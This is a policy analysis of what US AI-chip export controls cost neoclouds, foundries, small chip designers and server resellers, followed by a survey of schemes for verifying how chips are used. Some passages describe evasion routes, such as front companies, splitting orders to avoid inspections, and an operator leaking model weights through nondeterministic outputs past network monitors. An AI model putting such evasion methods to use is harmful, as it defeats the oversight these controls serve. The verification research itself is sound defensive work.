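Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. The deal works out at $80,000 per chip, so a contract for 333 B200s, roughly the number that reaches the threshold, would be worth about $27 million. A Chinese startup renting ten servers would therefore stay below the threshold, while any company training a large model would far exceed it.

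The threshold is fixed in TPP, so the number of chips it allows falls with each generation. A provider that replaces H200s with B200s can offer these customers less than half as many chips. If BIS doesn't raise the threshold, the license requirement will gradually reach smaller customers, and more providers will have to track how many chips these customers use.

BIS counts the capacity of "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 200 B200s to Chinese companies together exceed the threshold, although neither does alone.

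It is less clear whether a provider must add different customers' compute together. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to compute for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese customers rent 150 B200s each, each receives 5.4 million TPP, but together they receive 16.2 million. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise, so commenting to the agency on this question could save a provider a significant amount of money.

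### Finding the ultimate parent

The work is easier to price for a particular firm, so the estimates below are for an imaginary neocloud with its headquarters and two linked data centers in Malaysia. It has 3,000 B200s, 1,000 H200s and 60 customers, and it rents out each chip for $3 an hour. All of its costs are illustrative and assume staff time costs $100 an hour.

A cloud provider first has to find out who owns its customers. An employee asks each customer for its registration documents and a chart of its owners, checks these against company registers and a commercial database, and follows the chain of ownership up to a company that no other company controls. The employee then has to find out where that company has its headquarters, which may not be where it is incorporated. The listed parent companies of Tencent and Alibaba, for instance, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run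 from Shenzhen and Hangzhou.

Identifying a customer's owners is quick for a well-known listed company and slow for a private one with owners in places that don't publish ownership records. If 50 customers take three hours each and the other ten take 40 hours each, at $100 an hour the work costs $15,000 for the 50 and $40,000 for the ten. The total is $55,000, or a little over $900 per customer. The neocloud also spends a fixed $50,000 on written procedures, staff training and a year's access to the database.

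Customers that resell computing power take longer to check. The rule covers indirect access, so the neocloud also needs to know who the reseller's customers are. It can ask the reseller to run the checks and share the results, but resellers tend to guard their customer lists and have some reason to, since the neocloud could approach those customers directly.

Even an operator with no Chinese customers has to check every customer to know that it has none. It will also need the results whenever it buys more chips, because the seller has to ask what the data center will be used for.

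Even careful checks can give the wrong answer. The Institute for Security and Technology, writing about licensed chip sales to China, warns that shell companies can hide who benefits and that verifying a buyer's intentions inside China is "structurally very difficult". Those licenses carry heavier duties than an ordinary cloud contract. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists restrictions on remote access and on transferring model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Software can enforce some of these, but a provider still has to judge whether an unfamiliar customer is telling the truth about who owns it.

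A mistake can cost much more than the check. The anonymous Compute Law Blog puts the civil penalty for an export violation at up to $374,474. The law also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value if that is more, so wrongly transferring $25 million of servers could cost $50 million. If the neocloud thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a penalty, it would be worth paying $50,000 to remove the risk, nearly as much as it spends on tracing all its customers.

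Cloud providers could soon have to check their customers' ownership in more detail. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses they own at least half of, then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continues the suspension only until January 10, 2027. If the rule comes back, the neocloud will need to know the size of each owner's stake in a customer as well as the customer's ultimate parent.

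### Measuring what each customer gets

Suppose the checks turn up three customers with Chinese parents:

| Customer | Site | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 B200s | 7,200,000 |
| B | 1 | 100 B200s | 3,600,000 |
| C | 2 | 250 H200s | 3,958,000 |
| All three | Both | 550 | 14,758,000 |

If the three count together and the sites are linked, the neocloud is over the threshold.

These customers rent a set number of chips, so their computing power is easy to calculate. Customers who pay by the hour are harder to measure, because a cloud provider's billing system records chip-hours, while the threshold applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once. A customer that runs 400 B200s for one day uses 9,600 chip-hours and has 14.4 million TPP that day. One that runs 50 B200s for a 30-day month uses 36,000 chip-hours but never has more than 1.8 million TPP. A provider that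 relied on billing records would therefore pick out the second customer instead of the first.

The neocloud therefore needs software that counts the chips each corporate group can use at the same time across both sites, and blocks any order that would take the total past a limit. If engineers spend 400 hours building it, the neocloud has a fixed cost of $40,000.

### Applying, separating or refusing

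Our neocloud now has three ways to deal with its 14,758,000 TPP, and they differ enormously in cost.

The neocloud can apply for a license. BIS estimates that its application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but the applicant also has to explain who its customers are, what they will do with the chips and how the data center will enforce any conditions. With 80 hours of staff time and $25,000 for an outside lawyer, an application would cost $33,000, and almost the same however many chips it covers. If BIS refuses, the neocloud doesn't get the money back and still has to deal with its customers.

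The neocloud's expansion needs a license in any case, because it is a Malaysian company buying chips for Malaysia. If it orders 500 more B200s in servers costing $25 million, the seller has to apply for a license even if every future customer is Malaysian. An application costing the same $33,000 would add $66 per chip. If the neocloud has already borrowed the $25 million at 10 percent a year, every 30 days of waiting adds about $205,000 in interest, or $411 per chip.

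The neocloud can instead separate its workloads. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to customers from the listed places from their other work. Site 1 provides 10.8 million TPP to Chinese companies and site 2 provides about 4 million, so each would be under the threshold if the sites no longer counted as linked. The neocloud would need a lawyer's advice on how much separation is enough.

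Rewiring the network might take 600 hours, or $60,000. The larger cost is lost flexibility, because a provider with one big pool of chips can send spare capacity to whoever wants it, and it can't do that with chips it has fenced off. If 5 percent more of the 550 chips stood idle as a result, the neocloud would lose the rent on 27.5 chips:

27.5 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours = $722,700 a year

This cost recurs every year and rises with the number of chips set apart. Setting chips apart gives customer A limited room to grow. The customer could add four B200 servers at site 1, but a fifth would take the site over the threshold.

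Finally, the neocloud can drop customer B, which pays about $2.6 million a year. That would lower the total to 11,158,000 TPP, and the neocloud would not need a data center license. When chips are scarce, it might find another tenant within a month and lose only $219,000 in rent, plus whatever it owes B for breaking the contract. Dropping a customer that has done nothing wrong could then be cheaper than keeping it in a separate cluster. The license is in theory cheaper than either option, but a provider facing a February deadline may not want to rely on getting one.

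Whatever it chooses, the neocloud has to keep its evidence, generally for five years under US export rules. Customers can change owners in that time, and a European customer bought by a Chinese group would count as Chinese from then on. If storing the records and checking for new owners costs $30,000 a year, most of that is fixed, and the rest depends on the number of customers.

| Step | How the cost behaves | First-year cost |
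|---|---|---|
| Procedures, training and ownership database | Fixed | $50,000 |
| Trace ultimate parents | Per customer | $55,000 |
| Measure compute by corporate group | Fixed | $40,000 |
| Keep records and watch for new owners | Mostly fixed | $30,000 |
| *Then one of these* | | |
| Apply for a data center license | Per application | $33,000 |
| Separate workloads | Mostly per chip | $782,700 |
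| Drop customer B and find a new tenant in a month | Per chip | $219,000 |

The four steps that the neocloud can't avoid cost $175,000, or about $44 for each of its 4,000 chips. Renting out all the chips for a year would bring in about $105 million, so these steps cost less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Separating workloads would raise the total to about $958,000, or $239 per chip.

### The 2024 plan to identify every foreign customer

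BIS had earlier proposed a much broader check on cloud customers. Its January 2024 draft rule would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service, which is basic computing power and storage rented over the internet, to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rented. The required information included a customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and the identity of the people who ultimately owned the account. US resellers would have counted as providers, and providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks.

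Providers would have had to certify their procedures to the Commerce Department each year and report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

The two approaches have quite different costs. The November 2026 rule makes a provider investigate corporate groups in depth, and its license requirement applies only to large amounts of computing. The 2024 proposal called for a shallower check on a huge number of accounts, which is affordable only if software does nearly all the work. A hypothetical provider with 100,000 foreign customers that paid $2 for each automated check would spend $200,000. If 3 percent of the checks failed and an employee spent half an hour on each failure at $100 an hour, that would add $150,000. At a 10 percent failure rate, it would add $500,000 instead. The quality of foreign identity documents could therefore affect the total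 more than the price of the software.

A small reseller would have few checks to run but would still need a system. If a basic system cost $100,000, that would be $200 per customer for a reseller with 500 customers, compared with $1 per customer for a large provider with 100,000.

Industry groups objected that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States that wouldn't ask for the same information. This objection is reasonable for ordinary cloud services, because they are available from many countries and customers can easily switch providers. It is weaker for the newest AI chips, because the November 2026 rule applies to them wherever they are, including in foreign data centers.

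BIS had not issued a final version when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the AI training reports. He had issued the order that called for the identity checks himself, on the last full day of his first term.

### The $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled business

Customer checks cost our hypothetical neocloud thousands of dollars, while the reported losses since November run to billions. SemiAnalysis estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about ten times the size of Tencent's deal, and would cover the four unavoidable steps at nearly 72,000 operators like our neocloud, many more than exist.

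The estimate comes from a single research firm, about two weeks after the rule took effect. It combines delayed and cancelled deals, although a delayed deal may still go ahead. It also includes business that a provider may replace by renting the chips to someone else.

Other reports support the general scale. SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026) takes its headline from a Bloomberg report of November 25. In the SemiAnalysis article, Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver the servers they ordered, banks have paused loans, and operators that signed Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced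 Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that two Singapore ministries are consulting affected companies about the effect on their business.

SemiAnalysis's figure doesn't come with a split between the cost of monitoring and the cost of the prohibition. The test of imagining the same prohibition without any monitoring gives different answers for different deals:

| What happens to the deal | What counts as a monitoring cost |
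|---|---|
| BIS refuses a license to serve a Chinese company | Only the application and the wait |
| BIS grants the license after some months | The application and the wait |
| A project with no Chinese customers waits for a five-country license | The application and the wait |
| A bank or supplier abandons a project that BIS would have approved | The lost profit |

Case-by-case license review makes it hard to separate the costs of monitoring from the costs of the prohibition, because nobody yet knows which Chinese customers BIS will approve. The operators now selling their chips seem to expect refusals. If they are right, their losses are a cost of the prohibition. But the halt in shipments also affects buyers in Southeast Asia who may have no Chinese customers, and their losses from the delay are a cost of monitoring.

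For a rough idea of the proportions, suppose that 70 percent of the $12.58 billion is business that BIS would refuse, 20 percent is lawful business delayed by 90 days, and 10 percent is lawful business that the parties abandon. Suppose also that providers earn a 20 percent profit and that waiting costs 10 percent a year on the full value of the delayed contracts, which probably overstates the cost of the delay.

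| Part of the business | Value | Loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | $8.81 billion | $1.76 billion | Prohibition |
| Delayed 90 days | $2.52 billion | $62 million | Monitoring |
| Lawful but abandoned | $1.26 billion | $252 million | Monitoring |

Monitoring would then account for $314 million, or about 15 percent of the combined loss. The result depends mostly on the last row. If the parties abandoned 30 percent of the business needlessly and BIS would have refused only 50 percent, monitoring would account for about $817 million, or 39 percent.

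The prohibition probably accounts for the larger part, since the rule mainly targeted big rentals to Chinese companies, which are the most valuable contracts. But even on the first set of assumptions, monitoring costs far more than the checks themselves. Nearly all of the $314 million comes from delays and from lawful deals that fell through. The same amount would cover the unavoidable steps at about 1,800 operators like the Malaysian neocloud.

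## What falls on foundries, server makers, resellers and small chip designers?

Cloud providers check customers at the end of the supply chain. Earlier in the chain, a foundry has to judge whether a chip it makes for another company is restricted, and a server maker has to judge whether a buyer is the real user. Both depend on what other companies tell them, so US rules specify in some detail whose statements they may accept. Under these rules, a statement from Nvidia carries a lot of weight, but one from a startup may carry none.

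### Restricted unless somebody vouches for it

Under its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip when a foundry or packaging company wants to export it. Logic chips process data instead of storing it, and they count as advanced if they are made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one. Many phone and car processors meet this definition.

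A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has enough performance per square millimeter. A car processor with a TPP of 500 is far below both limits, but its foundry still has to rebut the presumption that the chip is restricted. Server makers and distributors don't, because the presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies.

There are three ways to rebut it:

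| Who vouches for the chip | What it has to state |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorized designer | The chip's performance is below the limits |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | The chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| An approved packaging company that packages the chip | The chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors |

The transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory (the stacked fast memory found in most AI chips). The January 2025 text gives no figure for 2028.

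A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If the process fits 130 million and the chip measures 250 square millimeters, the estimate is 32.5 billion, which is over the 2026 limit. The true number may be much lower, since few designs fill every square millimeter that densely. The foundry can get a better estimate by running standard software on the design file, but its contract may bar it from analyzing the file. The designer may then have to reveal more of its design than it wants to, or wait until January 2027, when the same chip would pass if it has no high-bandwidth memory.

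If nobody can vouch for the chip, the foundry must treat it as restricted. In early 2025, this could mean needing a license to ship it almost anywhere. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule suggests that licenses are now needed mainly for shipments to the five countries the rule singles out for diversion risk, including Malaysia and Singapore, and to countries that BIS lists over national security, missile or arms-embargo concerns.

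### Approved and authorized designers

BIS itself put the first 33 companies on the approved designer list. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but also Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. A separate list has 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC.

Other designers have to apply. An applicant tells BIS who owns it, which advanced chips it expects to design, how they will perform and what it knows about their intended uses. It also has to describe its record-keeping and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of government agencies then considers, among other things, the company's export compliance and whether it has a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips. A startup with credible plans to design chips can apply, but it won't have a long buying history for the committee to consider.

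"Authorized" is a status, and there is no public list of the designers that have it. Until December 31, 2026, a designer qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries made up largely of US allies.
- It is not located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and has no ultimate parent headquartered there.
- It agrees to give its foundry the information that BIS wants.

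An authorized designer can vouch for its own chips, as Nvidia can. The status also helps with restricted chips. A license exception that the November rule kept lets foundries send them to private companies in most countries for further development or production. For the most powerful category, it covers only chips from approved or authorized designers.

After December 31, 2026, a designer must also have applied for approval, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it submits the application. A designer that applies on the last day can no longer vouch for its chips if BIS hasn't decided by June 29, 2027.

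The rule is less clear for designers that applied early. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reads it as requiring an application within the past 180 days. On that reading, a designer that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status at the start of January, six months before one that applied on the last day. The summary of the April 2026 extension by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to give applicants 180 days from the deadline instead. A designer would want BIS to settle this in writing before paying for a production run.

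BIS moved the deadline from April to December partly to give itself more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told S&P Global (2026) that the extension meant allied designers didn't have to worry about their 180 days running out. Others saw the extension as a tacit admission that BIS had fallen behind. Jason Oxman, who heads a trade association for technology companies, asked Congress to give BIS more staff and backed a proposed $215 million increase in its budget. If BIS is still slow in 2027, the delay will hurt the applicants but not the 33 companies already on the list.

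### What foundries report

Every quarter, foundries report to BIS on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they sold to authorized designers, including product names and quantities. Each report is due 30 days after the quarter ends. Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers.

The foundry also has to complete a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about each authorized designer, such as whether the company lacks a website, whether its order is too large for a firm of its size, and whether it is paying more than the market price. Each "yes" is a red flag that the foundry has to resolve before it goes ahead. A new company could easily raise several red flags for innocent reasons, for example if it is keeping its product secret and investors in another country pay its bills.

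BIS argues that this arrangement keeps the burden minimal, because only a few foundries can make such chips and they are well placed to check the many designers they work with. The paperwork does look cheap. For example, if vetting a designer takes a foundry ten hours in the first quarter and two hours in each later quarter, at $100 an hour, it costs $1,600 in the first year, which is negligible on a $50 million order and only 0.3 percent of a $500,000 prototype run.

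The legal risk could matter more to a small designer. A foundry that accepts a false answer from a customer spending $500,000 may face a penalty far larger than its profit on the order, so it might reasonably prefer to give the production slot to a company it knows.

### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

The November rule, best known for requiring licenses for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, also removed two of the ways some designers could rebut the presumption. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, statements from foundries and approved packaging companies no longer work if the designer is in, or its ultimate parent is headquartered in, one of the listed countries of concern or one of the five diversion-risk countries. These designers can now rebut the presumption only through approved or authorized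 status.

The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia that order silicon just under the transistor limit from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. But according to the same report, the main users of these two routes were small and medium-sized designers without approved status, so the change also affects small designers with no connection to China. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and they could lose some of these customers.

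### Two small designers and a listed rival

Suppose two small companies, one in Seoul and one in Singapore, each design a chip for medical scanners. Each chip has 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 900, so neither chip is actually restricted. A large rival on the approved list sells a similar chip. As of January 2027, neither small company has applied to BIS.

| | Listed rival | Seoul designer | Singapore designer |
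|---|---|---|---|
| Who can vouch for the chip | The rival | The foundry or packaging company | Nobody |
| What they have to show | Performance | Number of transistors | Not applicable |
| Can the foundry ship to Singapore without a license? | Yes | Yes | No |

The rival sends its foundry a datasheet and can use any packaging company it likes. The Seoul designer has to use either its foundry's own packaging service or one of the 24 approved companies. If this restriction adds $2 per chip, an order of 20,000 chips costs $40,000 more.

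If the Seoul designer's next chip has 45 billion transistors, it exceeds every limit in the rule, so neither the foundry nor a packaging company can vouch for it, however modest its performance. The foundry would need a license to send the silicon to Malaysia for packaging, while the rival could make a chip of the same size and send another datasheet. The Seoul designer can avoid this for 180 days by applying to BIS for approval, and permanently if BIS grants it.

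The Singapore designer can't get those 180 days, because Singapore is not in either group of allied countries. Until BIS approves the designer, its foundry needs a license for every chip it ships to Singapore. The designer also depends on the foundry to apply, since the foundry is the exporter, and a foundry may not hurry for an order of 20,000 chips.

If the application takes 60 days, the designer might have to cover two months of payroll before it can sell anything. With payroll at $600,000 a month and an application cost of $33,000, the figure assumed earlier for a data center license, the total is $1,233,000, or about $62 per chip. Nearly all of that is payroll during the wait, and it would be lower if the staff had other useful work to do.

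### Selling the servers

Once the chips are in servers, the seller's main task is identifying the buyer. It checks everyone involved in the sale against the US government's lists of restricted parties, and it also has to find out who owns the buyer. In guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that sellers need a license if a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the buyer is somewhere else. This requirement dates from November 2023.

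The seller then looks at what the buyer plans to do with the servers. A freight company listed as the final destination is a classic warning sign, as is a buyer that won't say who will use them. A seller that notices a warning sign has to investigate, and if it can't resolve the concern, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

The duties continue when the servers are resold. A Malaysian distributor that sells to another Malaysian company may need its own license, even though the servers never leave the country. Manufacturers can ask distributors to name the end user and to seek permission before any resale, but distributors guard their customer lists, much as cloud resellers do.

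US export rules don't generally require sellers to visit buyers after delivery, though BIS can make this a condition of a license. The location checks in the defense bill would extend verification to many more exports. Some sellers already visit buyers to protect themselves, though the cost is hardest to justify on small sales.

As an illustration, suppose a reseller earns 5 percent on servers that cost $400,000 each, spends $1,000 to screen a buyer, and pays for one inspection at the rates assumed earlier, $10,000 per visit plus $2 per chip:

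| Sale | Reseller's margin | Screening and visit | Share of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server (8 chips) | $20,000 | $11,016 | 55% |
| 50 servers (400 chips) | $1,000,000 | $11,800 | 1.2% |

A reseller that visited every buyer would soon stop selling single servers abroad, or would charge much more for them. Visiting only large buyers would save money, but a smuggler could then avoid a visit by splitting up its orders.

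### The Super Micro prosecution

Failed controls can cost far more, as a case involving the server maker Super Micro Computer shows. Federal prosecutors in New York filed an indictment against three people on March 17, 2026, and a court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants are a sales manager in Taiwan, a contractor, and Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company. CFO Dive reports that prosecutors charged each of them with conspiring to violate export control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government.

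Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder and two others diverted servers with Nvidia chips worth $2.5 billion. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* describes the servers going from the United States through Taiwan to another company, which had them repackaged and sent on to China. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) adds that the official buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have to prove these accusations in court. They did not charge Super Micro, which has said it is cooperating.

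The arrests hurt Super Micro before any verdict. Its shares fell about 12 percent in after-hours trading that day (Fortune, 2026) and dropped sharply again the next day. Liaw left the board. The news looked worse because the company had broken export rules before. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) describes that earlier violation, a separate matter involving Iran.

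Inspections cost very little compared with sales on this scale. At $400,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers containing 50,000 chips. If the buyer had claimed to keep them in ten data centers, visiting all ten and counting every chip would have cost about $200,000 at the rates above, or less than 0.01 percent of the sales.

However, if the allegations are true, money may not have been the main obstacle. The accused include a director and a sales manager, people senior enough to push an order past a junior compliance officer. To guard against this, a server maker needs compliance staff who can stop a sale without the sales department's agreement. That is easier to arrange in a large company than in a reseller with eight employees, where the owner may handle both sales and compliance.

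### Testing H200s before they go to China

Sales of H200-class chips to China face the most elaborate checks in the current rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule combines certifications, customer checks and laboratory tests.

Only some companies can make the certifications on their own. An exporter has to promise not to delay US orders for any of its advanced chips, not only the model it wants to sell to China. It also has to show that the sale won't take up foundry capacity needed for US customers, and report how many units of the model have gone to those customers. Nvidia can look these figures up, but a server maker or reseller that wants to export H200s would have to get at least some of them from Nvidia, so the chip's designer can in effect decide whether anyone else can apply.

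The exporter also needs a lot of information from the Chinese buyer, including how the buyer secures the building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS allows it.

The laboratory must confirm the chips' processing performance, memory capacity, and memory and connection speeds. It can't have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they notify BIS of a replacement, so a careful exporter might pay to keep a second laboratory ready.

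BIS has published little about what this costs. It expected 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, and described the extra work of reporting test results as minimal. It gave no figure for the laboratory's fee, collecting the supply data or checking the Chinese buyer.

A laboratory's testing fee probably matters most for small shipments. If the laboratory charged $50,000 to set up its tests and $500 for each chip it sampled, testing 50 chips from a shipment of 10,000 would cost $75,000, or $7.50 per chip shipped. Testing 20 from a shipment of 200 would cost $60,000, or $300 per chip shipped.

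Getting the chips to the laboratory may cost more than the tests. The chips must be tested in the United States, and case-by-case review covers only exports from there, so an exporter can't send them straight from a factory in Taiwan to China. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff in January on certain advanced chips imported for customers abroad. On a chip with an assumed import value of $25,000, that would be $6,250, more than 800 times the testing cost per chip in the larger shipment. The tariff doesn't pay for any checking, so it isn't a monitoring cost, but an exporter deciding whether the sale is worthwhile has to add the two together.

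## How would the cost change if monitoring covered what chips are used for?

Laboratory tests, pings and customer checks don't show whether a chip is training a large language model or recommending products. US rules seldom depend on the difference, apart from the exception for recommender systems. Most proposals for collecting evidence of what chips do on a large scale come from researchers who study possible international agreements on AI, for instance between the United States and China.

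Checking use costs more than checking location because the evidence is itself valuable. A ping reveals only a distance, but to check a training run, a verifier has to establish which code, data and model the chips processed, and these are often the most closely guarded secrets of the operator or its customers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this tension the transparency-security tradeoff. The operator therefore pays both to produce evidence that it can't fake and to stop the verifier from learning anything beyond whether the operator followed the rules.

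The cost also depends on how much the two sides distrust each other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a domestic regulator could rely on cloud providers as intermediaries, while rival states may have no intermediary that both trust with the access monitoring requires. Most of the published designs are for rival states, so a domestic rule could cost less than those designs would.

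### Accounting for chip-hours

In the simplest approach, the operator declares its chips and logs what each one does, and the verifier checks whether the logged hours match the hours the chips had available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this "compute accounting". It aims to show that the operator doesn't have enough chip-hours left over for a forbidden training run. An operator with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If it can account for 83.2 million, the missing 4.4 million are equivalent to about 500 chips running all year. Whether that matters depends on the size of the run that the rule forbids.

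Storing the log is cheap. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip runs ten kernels (small programs) a second and that describing a kernel takes a kilobyte. At that rate, 100,000 chips produce a gigabyte a second, or about 31,500 terabytes a year. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a price of about €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive. The drives for a year's log would therefore cost about €563,000, or less than €6 per chip.

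The log may be false, so the verifier also re-runs a random sample of the work and compares the results. The chance of catching at least one false record is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^number of checks

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of an operator's records are false, 3,200 checks will catch the operator 96 percent of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a small operator needs as many as a large one. At an illustrative $100 a check, 3,200 checks cost $320,000, which is $3.20 per chip for an operator with 100,000 chips and $320 per chip for one with 1,000.

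Re-running the work also requires computers that both sides trust, because the operator has to hand over its model and data and the verifier has to believe the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data center that both sides build, maintain and secure together. Using a different type of chip from the original there would be impractical for anything but tiny samples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to one expert, emulating an AI chip on other hardware multiplies the cost by about 10,000.

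### What confidential computing costs in speed

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that shields data and models from whoever runs the machine, largely by encrypting them as they move between processors. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software it loaded, called a chip attestation. A verifier could use this record to confirm that an approved program ran, without seeing what it processed. Nvidia's recent data center chips already have this feature, so the main drawback for an operator is lost speed.

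Measurements of the loss vary widely. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 that kept swapping language models in and out of memory. Throughput (the work done in a given time) was 45 to 70 percent higher without confidential mode, so switching it on cut throughput by 31 to 41 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also used one H100, but ran one model at a time and measured how long users waited.

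The most careful comparison is Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran the same work on the same machine, which had eight B200s, and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

| Test | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| H100, swapping models | 31–41% less throughput |
| H100, smaller model | About 21% longer waits |
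| H100, larger model | About 27–30% longer waits |
| B200s, answering requests with well-configured software | 1–3% less throughput |
| B200s, answering requests with standard software | 30–40% less throughput |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% less throughput |

Asad and Grunseid also explain that software makes such a difference because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to the chip. The chip itself calculates as fast as before. Their test program needed about 181 commands to generate each piece of text. Confidential mode raised the time this took from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds when the program sent the commands one by one, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 when it bundled them into a single command. Training is harder to speed up, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data and have to encrypt all of it.

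If the imaginary Malaysian neocloud with $105 million in annual revenue sold everything it produced, losing 2 percent of its output would cost about $2.1 million a year, and losing 35 percent would cost about $37 million. Its unavoidable customer checks cost only $175,000. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the provider has engineers who can configure the software or can buy it already configured, which puts small providers at a disadvantage for now.

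The low figures need some caution. Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably wants the technology to succeed, and they tested a single machine, while a large training run uses thousands. They did not measure attestation time or the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. But some customers already want to hide their data from their cloud provider. If they would have used confidential mode anyway, the slowdown isn't a monitoring cost.

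A more serious problem is that the feature might not withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would, partly because researchers keep finding flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. Operators can fix some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the silicon are permanent. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

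### Monitoring the network instead

A verifier that doesn't trust the chips can monitor the data center's network traffic instead. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the computation is repeated. The operator can't substitute a more innocent record, because its hash wouldn't match.

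Storage is the largest cost that Cankaya and colleagues estimate. They assume a site with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, and 200 bytes of traffic for every token:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

Over a year, that comes to about 1.26 million terabytes, which would fill 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million. This is estimated to be less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. The drives cost €225 per GPU, and this figure is about the same for small sites, unlike the cost of sampling.

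The estimate covers the drives but not the servers, electricity or backup copies. It also assumes that each token is stored with a full set of labels, which is very wasteful. Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could cut the volume of data by several orders of magnitude. Even if the full system cost several times as much as the drives, it would be cheap compared with the chips.

A demonstration device is expected to take a small team of engineers a few months to build, with the parts costing less than the team's time. For illustration, five engineers paid $300,000 a year would cost $500,000 over four months. Nobody has tested the complete design. The design also requires people or cameras to guard the building, since a hidden cable or radio would bypass the device.

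Even with a perfect device, a dishonest operator could hide data in the slight differences that can appear when someone repeats a language model's work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Preventing this would require software that gives exactly the same answer every time. DeepSeek has released such software for its own model, apparently with little loss of speed, but an operator with many customers would need it for everything those customers run.

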